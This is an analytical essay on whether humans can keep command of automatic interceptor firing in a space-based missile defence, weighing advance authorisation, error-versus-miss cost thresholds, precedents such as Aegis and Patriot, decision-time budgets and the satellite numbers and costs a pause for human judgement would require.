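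If six missiles were heading for American cities and the defence fired automatically, it would be pedantic to deny that the official who had approved this response in advance was in command. The official foresaw this event, chose the response and would choose it again.

But suppose that the two governments agreed on Tuesday night to end the crisis, and that Wednesday's launch was an announced North Korean missile test that would have ended in the Pacific. In the first minute, the software's estimate of the path is too rough to rule out an attack, so the launch satisfies the rule and the defence fires. The official had decided that the defence should shoot at launches like this one, but the reasons for that decision disappeared overnight. Nobody asked the official to reconsider, and the rule produced a shot that the official would have refused.

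Or suppose that there was no missile on Wednesday and the system fired because of a faulty sensor. The official never authorised firing at nothing. At most, the official accepted some risk of error on Monday, and then only if the engineers had given an honest estimate of it. We might still hold the official responsible for the shot, as we hold a ship's captain responsible for a collision that happened while the captain was asleep. But being responsible for a shot is different from having decided to fire it, and defenders of advance authorisation sometimes present responsibility as though it were a decision.

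The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* describes a similar problem across military space operations, where software already acts in milliseconds on rules that people wrote months before. It argues that such systems make decisions on a state's behalf before any accountable person can reconstruct them, and calls for ways to audit them. An audit would help to assign responsibility for Wednesday's shot and to improve the rule, but it would come too late to supply the missing judgement.

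Whether people can keep command by deciding in advance depends on how much can change between arming and firing, and on whether anyone has to reconsider in the meantime. Both depend partly on the system's design. Permission to fire could expire after twelve hours unless the official renewed it. The official would then have to decide again knowing what had changed, such as a new agreement, and if everyone forgot, the defence could no longer fire automatically. The rule could also be narrower, covering only certain launch sites or only launches of several missiles at once. Both approaches have drawbacks, since permission might expire at the worst possible moment and an opponent who guessed a narrow rule could work around it. But a renewed order would be a more convincing "affirmative human decision" under section 224 than an old one that nobody had cancelled.

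Being able to stop the defence gives people less control than it appears to. It works only if someone notices the mistake before the interceptor hits, and people who supervise automatic weapons have a mixed record of stepping in. Some designs would ease this problem by releasing interceptors early and letting a person call them off in flight.

### Who decides that the threat has grown

Gopalaswamy and Dant support Guetlein's programme, Golden Dome, which they call "the right program". They agree with him that no human chain of command could deal with thousands of tracks in the time available, but object that he describes a slider without identifying who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and which shots the system then takes by itself and which it refuses. They also ask what happens when an object looks like a launch but could be debris, and when an adversary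 has learned what moves the slider.

The question about the adversary is the most awkward of these for Guetlein. If the defence becomes more automatic when certain things happen, such as missile units leaving their bases, an opponent can make them happen. China or Russia could stage an alert, wait for the Americans to hand more of the firing over to software, and then launch cheap rockets that resemble missiles. Or an opponent planning a surprise attack could avoid the usual signs and face a defence still waiting for human approval. Keeping the triggers secret would help, but an opponent could learn something about them by watching the defence's behaviour in successive crises.

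Gopalaswamy and Dant treat these as questions about authority, and they want them answered before the first interceptor enters service. They cite two recent cases in which forces failed to act on something they had detected or should have recognised. In December 2023 drones flew over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 nights in a row. Personnel at the base saw them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. A month later an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, while a friendly drone was returning. The defenders did not fire at the attack drone, and it killed three soldiers.

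These cases help correct the critics' view by showing that a force can also do harm by failing to act, and that rules agreed in advance might have prevented that harm. They are weaker evidence for automation. At Langley the commanders had more than two weeks but lacked permission. At Tower 22 the difficulty was telling friend from enemy, and a faster system would not necessarily have done that better.

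The two authors offer Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of rocket attacks, as a model. A radar detection can set off a warning within seconds without human involvement, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and have refined them over thousands of real launches. The comparison supports the general idea of advance authorisation, but the Israeli system works under two conditions that a space-based defence would lack. Its mistakes do little harm, since a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, so officials can learn from them. They also have thousands of real launches to learn from, whereas nobody has that experience with intercontinental attacks, and a space-based defence would have to rely on simulations and other countries' test launches.

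Gopalaswamy and Dant add that the Pentagon's contracts so far have paid for interceptors, satellites and launches, but none covers the rule that connects a sensor to a weapon. They want the government to specify this layer itself and to hire a contractor that sells none of the hardware to integrate it. They write from an industry point of view, and firms would like to win the work they describe. That is a reason to be careful about their remedy, but it doesn't make the question of who moves the slider less worth asking.

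Several people or organisations could make the decisions in advance. Guetlein's office develops and buys the system but would not command it. According to Air University's *Golden Dome will protect homeland, provide layered defense, leaders say*, US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, has set up Joint Task Force Gold to operate the system. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reports that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans on 30 September for a twelfth combatant command, though its role in missile defence, if any, is unclear. The president has authority over all of them.

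An officer in the task force could change the setting fastest, but would know less than the president about what another government was likely to do. That trade-off is severe for a single shot, because there may be only seconds to decide. But crises usually develop over hours or days, which leaves time to ask a president before raising the level of automation, and to ask again when the permission expires. People accept automatic firing because there is too little time to decide on each shot, but that does not justify leaving the arming decision to a junior officer or to software, or delaying naming the person who will make it.

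No official appears to have publicly answered the two authors by early December. The closest public statement is Lieutenant General Brian Gibson's remarks to DefenseScoop about the summer's tests, made two months before the authors wrote. Since those tests already included links between sensors and weapons, work on the connection may be further along than the list of contracts suggests. But anyone with access to such a link can use it to send an order to automate, and the Pentagon has not published who may give that order.

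## The view that automatic firing is acceptable for a weapon that only defends

Some supporters of missile defence think that who gives the order to fire matters much less for an interceptor than for a nuclear missile. An interceptor carries no nuclear warhead, so firing one at nothing wastes a piece of equipment, while failing to fire during a real attack may mean losing a city. They would accept many mistaken shots to avoid that, so they see little reason to slow the system down for a person to check each one.

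### Who has made this case

The clearest statement of this view from the 1980s is in the George C. Marshall Institute's *Issues in Strategic Defense* (1988), in which its panel on missile defence answered questions from the magazine National Review. The panel included Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, and John Gardner, a former director of systems for the Strategic Defense Initiative. Asked about a computer error that set off the defence when nobody had attacked, the panel compared this with a false alarm under the existing policy of nuclear retaliation, which could lead the United States to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons that nobody could call back. If the defence fired by mistake, the panel said, "very little happens", because many of the interceptors would leave the Earth for good and the rest would burn up on the way down without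 heat shields.

The panel had a good point about physical damage, but its comparison works only if the defence replaces retaliation. Elsewhere in the article, the panel wanted the defence to protect America's ability to retaliate. The United States would then have kept its nuclear missiles, along with the risk that a false alarm might launch them, and added a second system that could go wrong. The panel also didn't discuss how Soviet officers would interpret a mistaken firing. Its cost estimate assumed that only one interceptor in ten would be within range of the Soviet missile fields at any moment, and a system that wrongly detected a launch there would fire some of those.

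Robert Jarrell gave a similar reassurance a year later in the Heritage Foundation paper on battle management. He called fears that an accidental activation could start a world war "unjustified", and added that even lasers in orbit could not get enough energy through the atmosphere to do much damage on the ground. But he wanted a human commander to authorise the system to open fire, so he was treating the harmlessness of the weapons as a second safeguard.

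Lowell Wood, the physicist who devised Brilliant Pebbles, sounded less worried about supervision. He claimed that each pebble could perform its "purely defensive mission with no external supervision or coaching", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *‘Brilliant Pebbles’ a Last Hope?* Wood was describing what a pebble would be able to do, not necessarily recommending that it work unsupervised from the start of a battle. Arno Ledebuhr, who led the development of the pebbles' sensors, recalls in *Defense Dossier* (2025), by Schneider, Ziarnick and colleagues, that the pebbles were to work either under full direction or with full autonomy.

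Marc Rotenberg of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility replied to Wood in the same newspaper article. He warned that one errant pebble could kill people, and could do massive economic damage if it destroyed communications satellites.

The claim that stray interceptors would burn up also depends on the design. The part of a pebble meant to hit the missile was to weigh only 8.5 kilograms and have no protection against re-entry. But Ledebuhr now hopes that an updated version could reach deeper into the atmosphere to attack hypersonic gliders. Michael Griffin, a former head of NASA and of the Pentagon's research and engineering office, discussed this in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Virtual CRT Space Based Interceptors* in August 2025. He said that an interceptor has to be a re-entry vehicle itself to attack a glider from orbit. If it missed, such an interceptor might reach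 the ground. It would be small and dangerous mainly to whatever it hit, but nobody could promise that it would not damage a building.

Lisa Porter, who wants the command system to decide without human input, also took part in that discussion. She urged engineers to start experimenting with autonomous firing early, even against a raid of about five missiles, where they might not need it. Griffin agreed. Their reason was the lack of time, and neither claimed that a mistaken firing would be harmless. Griffin came closest to claiming this when the host asked about debris from collisions in orbit. He answered that once somebody starts a nuclear war, "my first concern is not going to be debris". That is sensible if a war has started, but an automatic system could wrongly conclude that one has.

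Different people have each made part of the argument that automatic firing is acceptable because mistakes have only minor consequences, so readers have to piece it together. The argument is stronger when it is stated in full, with numbers.

### When a shot is worth the risk

Let p be the chance that a launch is an attack, given what the sensors have seen, and q the chance that the interceptor works. Let M be the harm that a missed warhead would do, and F the harm of a mistaken firing. Firing prevents an average harm of p × q × M and causes an average harm of (1 − p) × F. The defence should therefore fire when

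p × q × M > (1 − p) × F

which is the same as

p > F ÷ (q × M + F).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a missed warhead would kill a million people, that the interceptor always works, and that a mistaken firing kills ten people on average, perhaps because it occasionally hits a rocket with a crew. The defence should then fire whenever the chance of an attack is above about 1 in 100,000. At that threshold, it would fire by mistake about 100,000 times for each real attack, and those mistakes would kill about as many people as stopping the attack would save.

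If a mistaken firing also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a war that kills 100 million people, F increases by 100,000 expected deaths and the threshold rises to about 9 per cent. If the interceptor also works only half the time, the threshold rises to about 17 per cent.

| Chance that a mistaken firing starts a war killing 100 million | F, in expected deaths | Threshold for p if q = 1 | Threshold for p if q = ½ |
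|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.001% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 100,000 | 9% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | about 1,000,000 | 50% | 67% |

Halving the interceptor's reliability at most doubles the threshold, while raising the chance of war after a mistaken firing from zero to 1 in 100 multiplies the threshold by 50,000. The dispute is therefore mostly about F, which depends on how an opponent would react to a mistaken firing. The Marshall Institute's panel in effect put F near the top row of the table, and critics who fear an accidental war put it near the bottom.

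The same numbers help to judge whether a human check is worth the delay. Suppose a check catches every mistake but takes long enough to lower q by one percentage point, which leads to 10,000 more deaths for each attacking missile. If F is 10, the check saves lives overall only when it prevents more than 1,000 mistaken firings for each attacking missile. If F is 100,000, it does so when it prevents more than one for every ten attacking missiles. People who think F is small can therefore reasonably favour automatic firing. However, no country has ever launched a nuclear missile at another, so even a ratio of 1,000 false alarms to each real attack is not absurd.

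Supporters of automatic firing can reasonably argue that the risk of war belongs in M as well as F, because a warhead that destroys a city could also start a war. In *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, Peters (2026) worries about an enemy that fires perhaps a dozen nuclear missiles to frighten the United States into giving way, and thinks defences should be able to stop at least a hundred. If each warhead that got through in such an attack had a 1 in 10 chance of starting the war that kills 100 million, M would be 11 million. With F at 100,000 and a perfect interceptor, the threshold would then fall from 9 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. The argument is much weaker for an attack with hundreds of missiles, because the war has already begun and stopping one more warhead will not prevent it.

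Other corrections raise the threshold. Golden Dome would have further layers of defence, and if those stopped half of the warheads, a boost-phase shot would prevent only half as much harm. A warhead can also survive a hit and fall short of its target, so q should count only the hits after which the warhead harms nobody.

### Ship guns, Aegis, Patriot and rocket defence

Armed forces already use defences that can fire without a human decision about each target. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx gun on its ships since 1980. In automatic mode, the gun uses radar and a computer to detect objects flying fast towards the ship, fires thousands of rounds a minute at them and corrects its aim by tracking the rounds. Its effective range is only a kilometre or two, which an anti-ship missile covers in a few seconds. Navies accept automatic firing here because nobody could give an order in time, the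 crew might die if the gun didn't fire, and stray rounds mostly fall into the sea. But in the 1991 Gulf War, an American frigate's Phalanx fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship Missouri had released to confuse an incoming missile. Several rounds hit the Missouri, though nobody died.

Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, controls missiles that can reach more than a hundred kilometres. Its crew can enter rules that describe a hostile object by features such as speed, height and direction, and can choose whether the computer recommends a shot or fires by itself at anything that fits. The Navy developed Aegis to survive Soviet missile attacks too large for sailors to deal with each target individually. It is the closest precedent for advance authorisation, since the captain approves the rules, decides when to switch to automatic firing and can stop it.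 The slower modes still depend on a person judging correctly. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser, the Vincennes, mistakenly shot down an Iranian airliner.

Patriot batteries defend bases and cities against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. In automatic mode, a battery fires at objects that its computer classifies as ballistic missiles, while operators watch and can intervene. The US Army accepted this because an incoming missile may be within range for only seconds, and because very few harmless things fall steeply at several times the speed of sound. The computer can still misclassify objects, as it did when Patriots shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003.

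Patriot also shows how hard it is to know q. After the 1991 war, President George H. W. Bush claimed that it had stopped 43 of the 45 Scud missiles it had fired at. According to Lamb, there was no clear evidence that it had stopped even one. Patriot has improved a lot since then, but a government that overestimates q by that much will set its threshold for firing far too low.

Israel's Iron Dome tracks short-range rockets, predicts where they will land and ignores those heading for open ground. It can fire automatically, though Israeli crews have generally kept an operator who can approve or stop a shot. Heavy automation was easy to accept because some rockets reach their targets within about 15 seconds and a wasted interceptor is a small loss compared with a hit on a town. RealClearWire's *Defending America or Inviting an Attack* (2025), an article in favour of Golden Dome, says Israel has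 made thousands of successful interceptions but acknowledges that none of the targets was an intercontinental missile.

These defences suggest only that people will accept automatic firing when the danger is close and there is little time to decide. In each case the target's position is already strong evidence of an attack. A missile flying just above the sea towards a warship has few innocent explanations, so p is high before the computer processes any other evidence. The crew can also warn friendly aircraft to keep away and switch the system off when it leaves the danger area.

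### What changes in orbit

Supporters value space-based missile defence for its reach. The Reagan Foundation's *The End of Sanctuary* notes that space-based interceptors could cover the whole globe, and Ledebuhr, in the collection by Schneider and colleagues, wants them to stop missiles from any launch point to any target. But a defence with that reach also has to deal with every peaceful rocket launched within its range. Although a captain can tell pilots to keep away from a ship, nobody can tell the world's space agencies to keep away from the constellation.

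The target would usually be over or near its owner's territory. Griffin says "you can hardly miss" a burning missile, since its plume is at roughly 3,000 kelvin. Seeing the rocket is therefore easier than knowing what it is for. A Scud falling on an American base in wartime is clearly an attack, but a missile climbing out of Siberia may be on a test flight. If a Patriot battery shoots at the wrong object, the people harmed are usually allies or civilians near the battle. A mistaken shot from orbit could destroy a Russian rocket over Russia during peacetime, so existing defences are a poor guide to how large F would be.

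An orbiting interceptor can also attack satellites, so it is hard to call it a purely defensive weapon. In the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's March 2025 discussion *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space*, Griffin said that a constellation could attack other objects in space, with a much better chance of success than against rising missiles. Critics had raised this problem in the 1980s. The Christian Science Monitor's *Not So `Brilliant'* warned that Brilliant Pebbles could destroy Soviet communications satellites and support an American first strike by intercepting the Soviet missiles that survived it.

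The Heritage Foundation's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* rejected the Soviet charge that defences would make a first strike possible, arguing that the United States had too few suitable missiles and warheads for the number of Soviet targets. That is a fair answer about a first strike, but it does not address the satellites. Whether the interceptors are used only for defence depends on a government's orders, which an opponent cannot inspect.

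The choice of sensor could make the claim that an interceptor only defends more or less believable. An interceptor built to detect a missile's hot plume would have trouble homing in on a cold satellite. Griffin would not build that kind. He thinks attacking intercontinental missiles in the boost phase is "a fool's errand" because any given interceptor has less than a 1 per cent chance of being close enough. He prefers interceptors that detect objects near room temperature and attack warheads in the midcourse phase. Those would be better suited to hitting satellites, but they would also have 10 or 20 minutes to act, which leaves time for a person to decide if the attack is small.

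## How many seconds there are, and what a pause for a human decision costs

A boost-phase interceptor has no such margin. Lamb and colleagues calculated the timetable for intercepting two North Korean missiles: the solid-fuel Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds, and the liquid-fuel Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds.

| | Solid-fuelled missile | Liquid-fuelled missile |
|---|---|---|
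| Satellites detect the missile | 30 seconds after launch | 45 seconds after launch |
| Software has a firing solution | 45 seconds after launch | 65 seconds after launch |
| Last useful intercept | 165 seconds after launch | 285 seconds after launch |
| Time left to fly if the interceptor leaves at once | 120 seconds | 220 seconds |
| Time left to fly after a 30-second pause | 90 seconds | 190 seconds |

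The liquid-fuelled missile climbs more slowly, so satellites detect it later, and the software takes 20 seconds instead of 15 to estimate its path. The interceptor has to hit it at least a few seconds before the engines stop, because a missile that has nearly finished burning can still reach part of the United States. The interceptor has to hit about 10 seconds sooner to protect the northern cities as well, and 20 to 25 seconds sooner to protect Alaska.

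The timetable includes no time for a human decision, so once the software has a firing solution, every second someone spends deciding leaves the interceptor one second less to fly. More satellites can make up for some of that lost time, but only up to a point. Wright (2026) estimates in *Space-based Missile Defense* that a missile with a three-minute burn is at an altitude of about 200 kilometres when its engines stop, and that the lowest practical orbit for the interceptors is about 300 kilometres. At the acceleration that Lamb and colleagues assume, an interceptor takes about 45 seconds to descend those 100 kilometres, even if the missile is directly below it. It would have to leave by about 120 seconds after the missile's launch. Against a solid-fuelled missile, then, no number of satellites could give anyone more than about 75 seconds to decide.

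Most of the calculations allow 30 seconds of decision time, but a person would not get all of it. Lamb and colleagues define decision time to include working out whether the rocket is a long-range missile, some other missile or a trick, and checking that the defence is working properly. Identifying an attack usually takes about 30 seconds by itself, so the time could run out just as the software had a definite result to show an officer.

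The deadline also depends on the type of interceptor. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Space Force's competition covers three types: one that hits missiles inside the atmosphere shortly after launch, one that hits them a little later in space, and one for the midcourse phase. The atmospheric type would have to strike well before the missile's engines stop, which would leave even less time for a pause than the figures here suggest.

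### Why 30 seconds can double the constellation

Lamb and colleagues calculated how many interceptors the United States would need in orbit with no pause and with a pause of 30 seconds.

| Attack | No pause | 30-second pause | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 | 125% |
| 10 solid-fuelled missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 | 125% |
| 1 liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 | 25% |
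| 4 liquid-fuelled missiles | 1,600 | 2,200 | 38% |
| 10 liquid-fuelled missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 | 38% |

The reason is mostly geometry. Their interceptor accelerates at 10 g, ten times the acceleration of a falling object, until it reaches 4 kilometres a second. This takes about 41 seconds, during which it averages half its final speed, so it covers as much ground as if it had stood still for 20.4 seconds and then flown at full speed. Its reach against a solid-fuelled missile is therefore

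4 × (120 − 20.4) ≈ 398 kilometres if it leaves at once, and

4 × (90 − 20.4) ≈ 278 kilometres after a 30-second pause.

Each interceptor protects a circle with that radius, so the number needed to cover the same part of the Earth is proportional to one over the reach squared. Here, the shorter reach requires (398 ÷ 278)², or about 2.05, times as many interceptors. The factor is 2.25 in Lamb and colleagues' figures. Most of the gap disappears if the interceptor also has to descend 100 kilometres. The descent uses up more of a short reach than of a long one, which raises the calculated factor to about 2.2.

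The same geometry roughly explains the totals. The interceptors' orbits cover a band from 45 degrees south to 45 degrees north, an area of about 360 million square kilometres. A circle with a radius of 398 kilometres covers about half a million square kilometres, so about 720 circles would fill the band if they fitted together perfectly. More are needed because circles must overlap to leave no gaps, and moving satellites never stay in an ideal pattern. Lamb and colleagues' method guarantees at least one interceptor in reach at every moment, which means that two are often in reach.

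Against the liquid-fuelled missile, the reach falls only from about 798 to 678 kilometres, and the number of interceptors needed rises by a factor of about 1.39, very close to the figures for a salvo. Lamb and colleagues give the reach in this case as about 1,000 kilometres, which is more than their assumed speed and acceleration seem to allow. Their constellation sizes fit a reach of 800 kilometres better, since doubling the reach from 400 kilometres should cut the number of interceptors to a quarter, which matches their drop from 1,600 to 400.

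By the same arithmetic, waiting 5 seconds to fire at a solid-fuelled missile adds about 11 per cent to the size of the constellation, and waiting 10 seconds adds about a quarter. Each further second adds more than the one before, because it removes a larger share of the interceptors' remaining reach. A 60-second pause would need at least six times as many interceptors as no pause.

All these figures favour the defender. They assume that every interceptor works, that the defence fires only one at each missile, and that the attacker uses no decoy rockets or evasive manoeuvres. They also leave out Alaska and the northern cities. Lamb's more recent *The "Golden Dome"* gives slightly higher figures of 4,000 interceptors for one solid-fuelled missile and 40,000 for ten, both with 30 seconds to assess the launch. The time is so short partly because a missile from the nearest Russian base could hit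 Seattle after burning for only 150 seconds. Lamb and colleagues think that choosing orbits that bunch the satellites over the latitudes where intercepts would happen might cut the number needed by up to half, though the spread of possible targets would probably prevent a reduction that large.

A defender could also keep the number of satellites fixed and build faster interceptors. Wright calculated the weights for 2,000 evenly spaced satellites and a missile that burns for three minutes. If the interceptor leaves at 45 seconds, it needs a speed of 4.4 kilometres a second and the whole satellite weighs 855 kilograms. If it leaves at 75 seconds, it needs 6.6 kilometres a second and the satellite weighs 2,490 kilograms. The extra 30 seconds almost triple the weight the defender has to put into orbit, because a faster rocket needs more propellant, and still more to carry that propellant.

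Wright's figures show the same contrast between fuels. For a liquid-fuelled missile that burns for five minutes, and with interceptors spaced further apart, the pause raises the satellite's weight by about a third, from 780 to 1,030 kilograms. Whether a defender can allow time for a human decision therefore depends heavily on which missiles it expects. The trend is towards solid fuel, which Russia, China and the United States already use widely and to which North Korea is now moving.

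Wright also considered hitting the missile up to 30 seconds after its engines stop. Even with a pause for a human decision, the satellite would then weigh 745 kilograms, less than the 855 needed for an earlier hit with no pause. But he cites Defense Science Board data showing that missiles can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout, so some of the warheads and decoys could escape before the hit.

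A pause would be no easier to allow if the interceptors were on ships or drones near North Korea instead of in orbit. Lamb and colleagues found that waiting 30 seconds would shorten a fast interceptor's reach against the solid-fuelled missile by about 135 kilometres. If the missile were launched from the north of the country, there would then be nowhere safe to fire the interceptor from.

### The price in dollars

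In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that an orbiting interceptor and its satellite would cost $22 million on average, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Each would last about five years before air drag brought it down, so a defender would have to buy four sets in 20 years. We can combine this price with Lamb and colleagues' numbers to estimate roughly what 30 seconds would cost.

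| Attack | Extra satellites for the pause | First set | Four sets, over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 solid-fuelled missile | 2,000 | $44 billion | $176 billion |
| 10 solid-fuelled missiles | 20,000 | $440 billion | $1.76 trillion |
| 10 liquid-fuelled missiles | 1,500 | $33 billion | $132 billion |

These sums are only an illustration, because the price and the numbers come from studies of different designs. The price is at least plausible for Lamb and colleagues' interceptor, which they assume weighs about 400 kilograms, with another 200 for the satellite around it. Their costs per tonne imply $19 million to $32 million for each one in orbit. Large orders might bring the price down. New Space Economy, summarising the budget office's report, gives about $3 trillion over 20 years for a constellation five times as large as the one the office priced but only four times as expensive.

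Other estimates vary much more. Stein and colleagues found figures from $1.3 million to $110 million per interceptor. They used the lowest in their calculations to be generous to the defender, and did not expect anyone to achieve it. At that price, the 20,000 extra interceptors would cost $26 billion before launch costs. Supporters of cheap mass production could therefore argue that a pause is affordable, but their argument would depend on a price far below what the United States pays for similar weapons today. The SM-3 Block IIA, a ship-launched interceptor that also destroys its target by hitting it, costs almost $30 million.

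A government whose budget limited it to 16,000 interceptors could fire at ten solid-fuelled missiles automatically, or at about four after a 30-second pause for a human decision. Defense One (2026) reported that Guetlein has told Congress "we will not go into production" if boost-phase interceptors in orbit are not affordable. The programme's managers may therefore have to choose between allowing time for a human decision and keeping the system affordable enough for Congress to fund.

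### Why the Congressional Budget Office needs fewer satellites

The budget office estimated that 7,800 satellites could take two shots at each of ten missiles launched almost together. Lamb and colleagues' estimate for ten solid-fuelled missiles is more than twice as high, at 16,000 satellites, even though it allows only one shot at each. Two shots at each of ten missiles require 20 interceptors within reach at once, so the budget office's estimate works out at 390 satellites for each interceptor within reach, compared with 1,600 in Lamb and colleagues' estimate.

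The orbits the office used make its low total more surprising. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026), these orbits pass close to the poles, so the satellites have to cover nearly the whole Earth instead of the band that Lamb and colleagues used.

Each interceptor in the office's estimate must therefore cover a much larger area. One explanation would be that interceptors fire 15 seconds after the missile is launched, as Stein and colleagues inferred. On Lamb and colleagues' timetable, satellites have not yet detected the missile by then, so the office would have had to assume much faster sensors.

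But the size of the constellation does not determine when the interceptors fire. The office listed interceptor speed as another main influence on that size, and a faster interceptor could leave later and still cover the same area. A slower-burning missile would also let the interceptor leave later. Lamb and colleagues estimate that only 400 satellites are needed to keep one interceptor within reach of a liquid-fuelled missile, which is almost exactly the office's ratio. The number also depends on the method of counting, because a model that allows small gaps in coverage requires fewer satellites than one that allows none.

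In Stein and colleagues' simple model, for a missile that burns for 190 seconds, delaying firing from 15 to 45 seconds after launch would increase the constellation by nearly half. Another 30 seconds for a decision would bring it to 2.3 times its original size. If they are right, Congress would be comparing the price of a fully automatic defence with whatever the Pentagon eventually proposes, and the published estimate contains no warning of this.

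### One missile leaves more time than ten

The pause weakens the defence mainly against a salvo. Suppose the United States has 16,000 interceptors, enough to fire at ten solid-fuelled missiles with no pause, and somebody launches only one. The defence now needs one interceptor within reach instead of ten, and the nearest is likely to be much closer than 398 kilometres. If the satellites are evenly spread, the arithmetic above suggests that the defence could wait about a minute after it had a firing solution and still hit the missile.

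This supports Guetlein's case for a sliding scale of automation. A defence built for a large attack could give a person time to consider a lone rocket without needing extra satellites, and a lone rocket is also the launch most likely to have a peaceful explanation. The rule could be to wait if there are one or two missiles and to fire at once if there are many. The software would have a rough count by the time it had its first firing solutions.

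Whether the United States gets this benefit depends on how it arranges the satellites. Wright analyses Brilliant Swarms, a proposal by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton that originally grouped the interceptors in fives. Five interceptors in the same place can attack five missiles, but they are all equally far from any single missile, so the other four don't provide more time. Spreading them out would provide more time against a lone missile without requiring more satellites.

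An attacker who knew the rule could launch missiles a few at a time to keep the defence waiting, but only within limits. Lamb and colleagues estimate that new interceptors move into place over a launch site within about 200 seconds, so the defence could treat launches further apart than that as separate attacks. If launches were closer together, each missile would use up some of the nearest interceptors and leave less time for the next decision.

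### Missiles that burn faster

Against faster-burning missiles, a pause would require an even larger constellation. If a solid-fuelled missile burned for 130 seconds instead of 170, and the last useful intercept were at 125 seconds, an interceptor that left at once would have 80 seconds to fly, while one that paused for 30 seconds would have 50. The pause would then quadruple the size of the constellation needed instead of doubling it.

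If a missile burned out in 100 seconds, which Richard Garwin thought possible in 1990, the interceptor could fly for only 50 seconds even without a pause. It would travel about 118 kilometres, or about 20 kilometres with a pause. A faster-burning missile also burns out lower in the atmosphere, so an interceptor in a 300-kilometre orbit would probably use the whole 118 kilometres just descending. Stein and colleagues are more hopeful, estimating that just over 5,000 interceptors could defend against four such missiles, because they assume that the interceptor is fired at 30 seconds and reaches full speed instantly. They acknowledge that this last assumption matters most against fast-burning missiles.

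The critics' argument that faster missiles will remove people from the decision applies only while burn times fall from about three minutes towards 100 seconds. In that range, firing automatically may save a defence that would otherwise be too slow. Below it, automatic firing does not save the defence either. If a missile burned out in 60 seconds, an interceptor launched 45 seconds into the burn would have too little time to reach it.

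The penalty for making missiles burn faster is disputed. Garwin's figure was 5 per cent more weight, while Stein and colleagues also cite a report prepared for the Strategic Defense Initiative's first big study, in which cutting the burn time to 60 seconds reduced the payload by less than 20 per cent. Garwin was replying to the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller, who had argued that Brilliant Pebbles would cost the United States less than the Soviet Union would have to spend to overcome them. But Canavan and Teller had allowed 600 seconds to attack an SS-18, including the time its bus took to release the warheads. Stein and colleagues put the missile's burn at less than half of that.

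Faster-burning missiles would carry a lighter payload, which could mean fewer warheads or decoys. A country that wanted them would also have to design, test and produce them, then replace the missiles it had. North Korea might find this difficult. Russia has already done some of the work, since its Topol-M reportedly burns much faster than the older Topol, partly to complicate defences.

Even so, the attacker could greatly underestimate the cost of a fast-burning missile and still spend far less than the defender. Lamb and colleagues put an additional long-range missile at about $20 million, and estimate that the defender would have to spend roughly a thousand times as much to match it. If a fast-burning missile cost fifty times as much, or $1 billion, ten would cost $10 billion. To counter ten missiles that burned for 130 seconds, the defender would need almost 29,000 more interceptors even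 with no pause, which would cost over $600 billion at the budget office's price.

### Launching first and deciding in flight

In all the calculations so far, the interceptor waits until the software has a firing solution. In *Space-Based Missile Defense with Early Interceptor Launch Strategies*, Priedhorsky and Wells (2026) propose launching it as soon as the defence has identified a threat, before the missile's exact path is clear. The interceptor would set off in roughly the right direction and correct its course as estimates of the missile's path improved. In their simulations, this extended each interceptor's reach, so a defender would need substantially fewer interceptors.

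Both had worked on Lamb and colleagues' study, which cites a contrary finding. In 2012 a study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found it counterproductive to commit an interceptor before the 45 or 65 seconds in the timetable above. Wright explains that shortly after detection, the defence is still very unsure of the missile's direction and of where the interceptor should meet it. An interceptor fired then has to carry extra fuel to correct its course, which makes it heavier. Wright therefore doubts a suggestion by Booz Allen's presenters that tracking with artificial intelligence would allow very early firing. Even if it were possible, he thinks it would probably be a poor strategy.

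The two findings may each be right about a different kind of rocket. An ordinary booster burns out after some tens of seconds, and from then on the interceptor can steer only with the small thrusters on the part that hits the missile. In Wright's design, the fuel for those thrusters and its tanks already raise the weight of that part from 30 to 95 kilograms. Priedhorsky and Wells want motors whose thrust can vary widely, which could save much of their power until the missile's path was clearer. Their idea depends on building such a motor without adding much weight, and on reliable early detection, a problem they leave for later work.

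If detection does not improve, firing earlier could make the constellation moderately smaller. An interceptor that left at 30 seconds, when satellites first detect a solid-fuelled missile, would gain 15 seconds of flight and about 60 kilometres of reach. At best, that would reduce the constellation needed against one missile by a quarter, from 1,600 interceptors to about 1,200. The actual reduction would be smaller because the interceptor would spend some of the extra time flying in slightly the wrong direction or holding back its thrust.

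Firing interceptors early could benefit human control more than the budget. If an interceptor can take orders in flight, a person does not have to decide before it leaves. Against a solid-fuelled missile, an interceptor fired 45 seconds after the missile's launch would hit the missile at about 165 seconds. It would need roughly the last 10 seconds for hard manoeuvring towards the target, so it could still take an order until about 155 seconds. The person would have about 110 seconds to decide after the first firing solution, compared with 30 in the designs that pause, and would see almost all of the missile's burn. This would not require a larger constellation.

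How much control this gives depends on whether the interceptor continues unless a person stops it, or steers away unless a person confirms the attack. Steering away by default is close to having a person approve each shot, though an enemy could defeat it by jamming the confirmation. It would also raise a new question under section 224, the 1987 law on boost-phase defences, about whether a defence starts firing when an interceptor leaves its satellite or only when a person confirms the attack.

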